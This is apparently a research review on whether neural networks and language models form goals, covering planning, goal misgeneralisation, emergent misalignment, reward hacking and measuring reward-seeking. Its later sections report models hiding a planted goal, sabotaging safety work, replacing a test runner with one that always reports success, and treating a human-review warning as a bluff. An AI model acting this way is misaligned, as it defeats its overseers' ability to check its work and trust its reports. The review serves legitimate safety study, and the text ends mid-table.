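Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 by combining the results of separate pathways. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and the two results together give 95. To find these pathways, the researchers trained a substitute network whose units, called features, often correspond to a single recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced each other, then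 checked the results by changing the same features in the real model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as a person would, which was not the method it had used. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned its own way of doing it.

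The model also uses its feature for "6 plus 9" outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, because adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. The feature computes a narrow rule, but the model uses it in many contexts.

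These results count against the argument that training favours short programs, at least if "short" means short in a language like Python. Training could have produced a compact algorithm for addition, but in these models it produced a patchwork of methods. The results aren't direct evidence about goals, though, because a sum has the same right answer whatever the system is trying to achieve.

### Writing towards a rhyme

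The same Claude model also plans. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Its second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end.

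When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the word whose feature they had added in 70% of cases. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, so the model's choice of ending influenced the words leading up to it.

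A planned rhyme is a very small goal model, since changing the target word changes how the language model writes the line. However, the target lasts for only one line and depends on the line before. The evidence that the language model compares alternatives is also weaker than for the Sokoban network.

Claude 3.5 Haiku contains both rules that add numbers and a mechanism that steers towards a chosen word. We can't infer from either finding how the rest of the model works. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

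### Planning one task at a time

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two effects of a model's representation of a future word. The representation must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). A representation should not count as planning just because a probe can use it to predict the word, since the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable even though the program has no plan.

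Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers silenced the largest model's internal features representing the coming noun, it got more of these cases wrong. Strengthening such features corrected many of the errors in the middle-sized models, which seem to contain a weak version of the same mechanism.

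The Qwen models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the earlier words in the new second line led up to that rhyme no better than those in the original did. The models usually retrieved the rhyme sound near the end of the second line.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning abilities develop piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks. A model first learns to plan where planning is common and most reduces its training error. Planning can resemble a heuristic in that a model may plan in one kind of sentence but not in another. Finding a plan in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network contains a general planner.

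Planning did improve with size, and these models are far less capable than the strongest current ones. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that ordinary training on text does little to reward planning. If a model would have written "a" where the text has "an", training supplies "an" and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which should reward planning more.

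The location of the plan also varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme, and did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced every layer:

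| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models also had this information there, but used the earlier rhyming word instead. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large for the small sample to matter much.

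### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, keeps pursuing a target when something is in the way. Couplets can't show this because they involve no obstacles. The model receives a complete text map of a grid, with symbols for the agent, the walls and the goal, and outputs one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to dense mazes.

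In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, and in the largest, 78.7% were. The figure was 100% in grids without walls and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. If the agent had relied on a habit like the cheese-seeking network's preference for the top-right corner, these changes would have affected its performance.

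The researchers then changed the task. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but 75% of the agent's mistaken moves still took it closer to the key. Other grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key.

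The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because its training data included descriptions of games. The prompt for these tasks also included an explanation that keys open doors, which may have made the mistake more likely.

They also trained probes to reconstruct the map from the agent's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It located the agent and the goal only approximately, but its best guess for each was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from false beliefs about the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

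That evidence is only moderate. The agent has four possible moves, so some of its mistakes will look sensible on a blurred map by chance. Its moves also generally fitted the real map at least as well as they fitted the reconstructed one.

Another probe was used to test whether the agent's activations encoded a plan. Using activations from just before the agent began its written reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time. Using activations from after the reasoning, it was correct 66.5% of the time. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the activations contain some information about the route, but most of it concerns the next step or two.

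Causal interventions gave less clear results. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did, but doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal where the model stores its target. As with the edits to the maze network, moving the target doesn't change what the agent seeks. The prompt supplied the goal throughout, so the study shows how the model pursues an assigned goal but not whether it has any of its own.

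### Good moves that the models did not make

A model can also contain information about which action is better and still choose the worse one. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models. One task used a 5 × 5 grid where the agent could see only neighbouring cells, though the prompt kept a record of everything it had seen. The other was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request.

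In the grid, the researchers defined the value of a move *a* in situation *s* as

*V*(*s*, *a*) = −*d*(*s*ₐ, *g*)

where *s*ₐ is the cell the move leads to and *d* is the shortest distance from there to the goal *g*, treating unseen cells as free. For WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times after clicking on each product and averaged the final scores. They then trained linear probes to rank the available actions, using activations from before the model began its answer.

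The probes often identified a better action than the one the model chose. In the grid, they were right in at least 95% of the situations where the model was wrong. Cases where the model was right and the probe was wrong were rare in the grid, and in WebShop they were less common than the reverse.

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models use this information. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe reads had little effect on the models' choices. A second method, Natural Value Transport, worked better. In the grid it has three steps:

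1. Show the model the same situation twice, with one cell marked free in one version and blocked in the other.
2. Record how the probe's four values change (Δ*v*) and how the activations change (Δ*h*). Over many such pairs, fit a matrix *B* so that Δ*h* ≈ *B*Δ*v*.
3. To favour a move during a task, choose the change in values that would make it look better, multiply this by *B*, and add the result to the activations.

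This made the favoured action more likely, most consistently in the later layers. Random changes of the same size had a less consistent effect. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers used the probe to pick the better action and this method to promote it. Outcomes are success rates for the grid and average scores out of 1 for WebShop.

| Task and model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong | Outcome without and with steering |
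|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Steering may not account for all of the improvement in the grid, because the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move. The models also may not compute these values at all. The probes were trained on correct distances, and another probe could recover the whole observed map with high accuracy, so a value probe might itself have computed which move was better from information about walls and the goal. Because the probe was linear, it could compute only a limited amount, but that doesn't rule this out.

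On either reading, the models' activations contained information that would have improved their choices, but the models often did not act on it. The chess network that found the right move and then played a safer one failed in a similar way. An auditor who took the value signal to be the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong action in more than a third of situations.

### Goals that a search could miss

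Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model has no goal because they didn't find one. Several of these studies would have produced false negatives if the researchers had stopped earlier. In the GPT-OSS-20B grid experiments, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of cells in the 11 × 11 grids, but a slightly more complex probe identified 75.7% from the same activations. Luo and colleagues would have found little influence on the models' choices if they had pushed the activations only in the direction the probe reads. Most of Ma and Rui's models get the rhyme from a word rather than from the line break, so looking only at the line break would suggest that they ignore rhyme.

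Failing to find a goal inside a model is stronger evidence that there isn't one if the same method has already found a goal that researchers knew was there. In an experiment Anthropic describes, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models. The model was reluctant to admit this when asked, but the researchers used interpretability methods to find features related to those biases. A goal that arose by accident, or that was spread across many features, might be harder to find than a planted one.

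### Shared maps of the world

If different models represent the world in the same way, results from one might apply to others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either should come to represent it similarly.

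Researchers compare two networks by checking which things each represents as similar, such as whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "jellyfish" in both. Comparing their activations number by number would be meaningless, because each network arranges them differently. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes how Huh gave five vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave 11 language models the captions. The more powerful the models were, the more similar the vision and language models' representations were. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven separately trained models of materials developed the same periodic organisation of chemistry, despite their different designs and training data.

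Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, thinks they are wrong. He points out that Wikipedia pictures and captions are meant to contain much the same information, whereas people visit art museums because a catalogue can't replace seeing the art. Christopher Wolfram, who has studied similarity between language models, warns that results from one dataset may not hold for more unusual data. Phillip Isola, the senior researcher on the original paper, accepts that the issue is unsettled but thinks that what models have in common explains more than their differences do. The evidence so far supports growing similarity on fairly ordinary material, but it doesn't show that all capable models will eventually share one representation.

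Even complete convergence would apply only to world models, not to goals. Networks that predict the same world have a reason to develop similar models of it, because an inaccurate model leads to wrong predictions. No observation can show a goal to be wrong in the same way. A burglar and a night guard can use the same floor plan, and a more accurate one would help both without making their aims more alike.

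Models could still end up with similar goals because their developers use similar texts, rewards and instructions. That similarity could disappear if developers changed their training methods. Shared concepts might also give models a similar range of possible goals. But two models can have the same concept of reward even if one has reward as a goal and the other only predicts how graders behave.

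## Experiments on what narrow training generalises to

Researchers can also train a network on a narrow task that several aims or habits would solve equally well, then test it in situations where those aims and habits lead to different behaviour. The training should affect behaviour in a wide range of situations if it builds one goal that governs the whole system, but mostly in situations similar to the training task if it builds separate habits.

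### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The agents still dodged the obstacles, whereas agents whose skills had failed would have died or got stuck. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong target.

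As with the network that went past the cheese, this behaviour could come from a planner with the wrong goal or just from a rule, such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way". *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a program that cycled at random through three rightward moves. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. In one level the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can happen without it.

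The agent's behaviour in another of their games is better explained by a simple rule than by sensible planning. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen. A planner would do this only if its world model treated the inventory as part of the maze. A rule of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains the behaviour without that assumption.

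The CoinRun agents also had two parts that learned different things. An "actor" chose the moves, and a "critic" estimated how much reward would follow, which guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. This shows that training can produce a target in one part of a system without passing it on intact to the part that acts. It doesn't show that the agent's behaviour was divided, because only the actor controls the moves.

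Training on more varied levels can correct the goal an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. Mazes required more variation, and agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

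A network's internal mechanism can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent, a simulated mouse, as it learned to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random place in the rest. The network first developed internal structure for games where the mouse started below or to the right of the cheese, as it always does when the cheese is in that corner. Structure for other directions came later. After the agent's moves had essentially stopped changing, several measures of the network's complexity continued to fall, and its internal responses to two groups of starting positions, which had differed, became more alike. This hints that long training can combine separate mechanisms into something simpler,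 at least on a small grid, but it doesn't show that the simpler mechanism is a goal model.

### Training on one goal after another

Modern AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it matters whether a later goal replaces an earlier one. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using small mazes containing an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

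They trained one agent on each of 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents in total. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first across 100 mazes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

Training had never asked these agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a single score for each agent and predicting its choices from the difference:

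P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

No set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences, like the trader in the money pump. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

This consistency doesn't require a goal model, though it is more than one might expect from a loose collection of habits. If each feature attracts the agent with a fixed strength, the agent will rank the features consistently. In the same way, a moth that flies more readily towards brighter lights ranks lights consistently.

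Some features had much more influence than others. Agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, with crosses the strongest feature and black the weakest. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the agents' convolutional network, a type KataGo also uses. Agents also continued to value features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal did not share them. Agents trained on more features sought more kinds of object, so the second stage added to what the agents sought instead of replacing it.

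Brown and Young then tried to predict the choices from an agent's training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, *w*, which is also the number of colours and shapes. The value of an object with features φ is

*v* = φ · *Sw*

where *S* is a table, shared by all the agents, of how readily the network learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. In an idealised version, training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and then stops.

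To illustrate this prediction with invented numbers, suppose the fixed level is 5, and that an object's shape receives four fifths of any increase and its colour one fifth. Training on a blue cross then makes crosses worth 4 and blue worth 1. If training switches to a red cross, the shape already supplies 4 of the required 5, so training adds only 0.8 to crosses and 0.2 to red. Crosses are now worth 4.8, red 0.2 and blue still 1, so the agent values the red cross at 5 and the blue cross at 5.8. Offered both, it should go to the blue one about 69% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only red crosses. In the real agents too, old values persisted, and a feature shared by both goals held back the learning of new values.

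The method predicted choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that ignored everything before the last stage of training. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse, so in these experiments what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order.

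What these agents seek can therefore be described briefly, but as a sum of attractions rather than a single target. The study also used only one type of network, one type of task and one run per training sequence. The agents' preferences between objects can't show whether they plan their routes.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

Narrow training can affect a language model's behaviour far beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it at all.

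The same paper describes cleaner versions of the effect. The new training sets covered other kinds of bad advice, and the resulting models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% before. The effect appeared in three families of models, including one model with only 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original network alone. A rank-1 adapter turns the activations *x* into a single number and adds that multiple of a fixed direction *b*:

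change = *b* (*a* · *x*)

An adapter this small can't contain separate instructions for lying, giving dangerous advice and so on, so the original model must already contain most of what produces the misconduct, and the adapter brings it out.

Anthropic's proposed persona selection model treats the assistant as one of the many characters a language model learns to simulate. If this account is right, training on insecure code shifts the language model towards a different sort of character, one who would also give bad advice about money or medicine.

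If this is right, emergent misalignment counts against the idea that a language model's habits are independent of each other. But a model could have a character without having a goal, just as a person may be careless, spiteful and dishonest without working towards any particular outcome.

### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of this narrow solution with those of the general one, and found the general one much easier to reach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and look for a narrow solution in another way.

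*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes experiments in which researchers trained models on risky financial advice and other narrow data, and used the training loss to measure how well each model reproduced the training answers. In most cases, the better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on one set of data with 29 different learning schedules, which control how large each training step is. They found no sign of a narrow solution, which would have shown up as a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other questions. The differences that did appear shrank as they asked more test questions, as random noise would.

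This supports the view that training finds the broad solution more readily, but the evidence is only a failed search with one training method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all 29 runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions with equally broad effects.

Other results from the same study make the broad solution look less like a new goal. Models trained on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions on the website Stack Exchange became broadly misaligned, but so did models trained on the most upvoted answers, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to be malicious, so some of the effect may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training.

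The misconduct was also uneven. One set of harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question, where higher means more harmless. The model's activations for a question before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness afterwards. A model with a new overall aim of doing harm would presumably try to do so on more of the questions.

It remains unclear how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, but later traced most of this to a difference in answer length. With matched lengths, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The misalignment was also very sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

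The way misalignment is measured adds to the uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which misalignment scores for the same answers changed substantially with different judges or cut-offs. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The broad solution may be more stable than the narrow one while training continues on the same data. But it may also be easy to reverse with different data, whereas a goal that a system actively protected should be harder to remove.

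### When models learn to cheat

In the experiments so far, language models imitated examples of bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also lead to bad behaviour through reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring, for instance by tampering with a test instead of writing code that passes it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to cheat in training can also generalise broadly. They gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the model began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work, at about the point where it learned to exploit the scoring. Telling the model that cheating is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting,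 reduced the wider misconduct. The way the behaviour generalises therefore seems to depend on how the training presents the cheating as well as on the cheating itself.

Attempts to reproduce this in open models have had less consistent results. The UK AI Security Institute reliably produced reward hacking in Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, but wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs.

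In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding tasks that rewarded cheating, without first teaching them about the hacks. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS-120B learned to replace the program that ran the tests on its code with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, mainly ones that involved code. But misalignment scores stayed near zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

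The researchers also tried to provoke wider misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating unsafe and completely unacceptable, while still rewarding it. The models kept cheating, but their results on the other tests barely changed. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples, so they were not immune to it. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of tricks. Some of their colleagues report similar unpublished failures, so the published successes may make broad generalisation from reward hacking look more common than it is.

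It is hard to say which difference between the experiments matters most. Anthropic's model was given information about reward hacks in advance, which might have linked them to a single kind of character. The open models may have encountered enough different hacks to learn them separately. Their developers' safety training might also have weakened the link between cheating and other misconduct.

*RL creates split personas* suggests another explanation but reports no new experiments. Its hypothesis is that after enough reinforcement learning, a model adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. On this account, a model could cheat blatantly on coding tasks and behave well in conversation, so tests in one context would reveal little about its behaviour in the other. This resembles Kokotajlo's if-else compromise.

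### Carrying good behaviour over

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by replacing 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run with realistic conversations in 12 domains. In these conversations, they rewarded the model for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only ordinary data.

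The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking and mental health, among other things. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A more demanding version used only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health:

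| Evaluation (higher is better) | Ordinary training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

All but the last of these differences were statistically significant. It would be hard to explain the first by habits specific to medicine.

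The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers used the conversations from all the domains but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on seven of them.

Part of the gain could come from a much simpler habit of refusing more often. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of the time across the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday chats the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, it still did better than the ordinary model on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user data, though the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

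The new behaviour was also harder to change. A prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally to a prompt for a careful adviser. The trait-trained model was also less affected by later training on bad medical advice than a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, but any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

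Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that aligned behaviour may depend on relatively few underlying tendencies. Their survey of models from o3 to GPT-5.5 gives this moderate support. If one tendency governed everything, models that did well on one alignment evaluation would do well on the rest, but the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The largest common factor explained 28.2% of the variation. This is more than the roughly 15% to 21% expected by chance, so the evaluations have something in common, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

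The common element could be a very broad heuristic rather than a goal, with no outcome for the model to plan towards. For example, a tendency to be honest would improve answers about medicine, reports about code and written reasoning, because a model can deceive in all of them.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. They reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, including better behaviour in new domains and more resistance to harmful prompts, but the effects were much weaker on other models. They suspect their data were not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. For now, the transfer looks real but may depend heavily on the model and the data.

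### Sixty runs of one model

All these experiments measure how far the effects of narrow training spread within a system. Whether the same training would produce the same result if repeated is a separate question.

For *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, in October 2026, mostly on questions about the model itself, along with moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward it wanted to give itself, from 0 to 9, and used that number as the reward. Zhong gave no criteria for a good answer. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong also told the model in the question that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

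Runs that used the same version of the question started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all 60 runs ended somewhat differently. One model claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China and another Llama 3. Others became blissful, became loyal to the Party, or wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Within each run, however, the model's answers to different questions were largely consistent.

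Zhong calls this a toy project. Many of the models tended to answer yes to any question, which could make them look more consistent than they were. Talking consistently also falls far short of having a consistent goal. The reward was unusually permissive, and because the model both wrote the outputs and judged them, random differences early in training could easily build on themselves.

Even so, Zhong's models resemble the imagined maze networks, which each kept to one target but did not all keep to the same one. Each of Zhong's models had some internal unity, but they did not converge on a common result. The CoinRun agents were nearly the reverse. Repeated runs produced the same tendency to run right, but the actor and critic within an agent had learned different targets.

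The starting model also affects how much runs converge. *What am I, if not an AI?* trained two models to stop describing themselves as language models. In most runs, Mistral 7B came to describe itself as a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of people, mostly working-class and from rural America. The reward didn't specify what the models should be instead, so what each had learned earlier seems to have shaped the identity it adopted.

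Theories about which goals are simplest or most common can, at best, predict what training tends to produce across many runs. A developer usually has one finished model. If the reward allows as many different outcomes as it did in Zhong's experiment, tests on that model would reveal little about what a second run would produce.

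## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces a general drive for reward

If varied training produces a single aim, that aim is most likely to be reward. A coding exercise, a maths problem and a conversation about health have little in common, but a grader scores the answer to each. The aim "do what the grader rewards" therefore fits every training environment, whatever the developers chose to reward, while an aim such as "pass the tests" fits only some.

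Training also has no direct way to remove this aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from researchers at Apollo Research, points out that a developer can't reward a model for not trying to get reward. Whenever a model notices that the grader rewards something its developers did not intend, following the grader earns more reward, and training strengthens the tendency to do so. A model that misjudges what the grader rewards will lose reward, but further training should usually correct the misjudgement without changing the aim.

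### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward-seeking is a reason for behaving a certain way, but people often confuse it with reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer in a test, or a monitor in deployment.

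Reward hacking can occur without reward-seeking. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a grader, so it can't have been trying to please one.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a language model notices that it could hard-code the expected test results. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. Its developers get the behaviour they wanted, but the model might have cheated if it had expected to get away with it. Someone who saw only the code could not tell this model from one that never considered cheating.

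### Asking for an odd number

One way to tell such models apart is to put a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple version, which used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. The prompt asked for a random odd or even number, while a stray block of metadata suggested that the opposite kind would earn reward. When a user asked for an odd number and the metadata favored an even one, one late checkpoint answered 4.

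Later checkpoints followed the hint more than earlier ones. They ignored it when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so they were not just copying whatever was in the metadata. The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, which it decoded entirely in its reasoning. It sometimes followed the hint despite a statement in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. When the prompt included a warning that a human would review such answers, the checkpoint sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

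But results from prompts are hard to interpret, because a capable model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.5 a prompt in which a grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. In one transcript, the model treated the contrast as a test and wrote what the users wanted. A model that serves users would do this, but so would a model that expects the real grader, unlike the one in the prompt, to check whether it serves users.

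### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The July 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI avoids this problem by changing the model's beliefs through training. It uses synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbook chapters that all treat some claim as fact. The model then tends to act as if the claim were true, and the prompt contains nothing to make it suspicious.

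Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to show whom it is trying to please. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and starts using them in place of longer for-loops, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users like them too. A model made a similar inference in early trials. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that EU law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started writing them.

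The full method therefore sets the grader against another authority:

1. Choose a matter of style with two options, such as comprehensions and for-loops. Neither option is better, so the model has little reason of its own to prefer one.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions, and about as many in which users prefer for-loops. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how AI models behave, because the model might imitate any behaviour they described.
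3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

### The grader gap

Let *R* be the share of answers that use comprehensions. The grader gap is

gap = *R*(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − *R*(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

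Some made-up rates show how it works:

| Model | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
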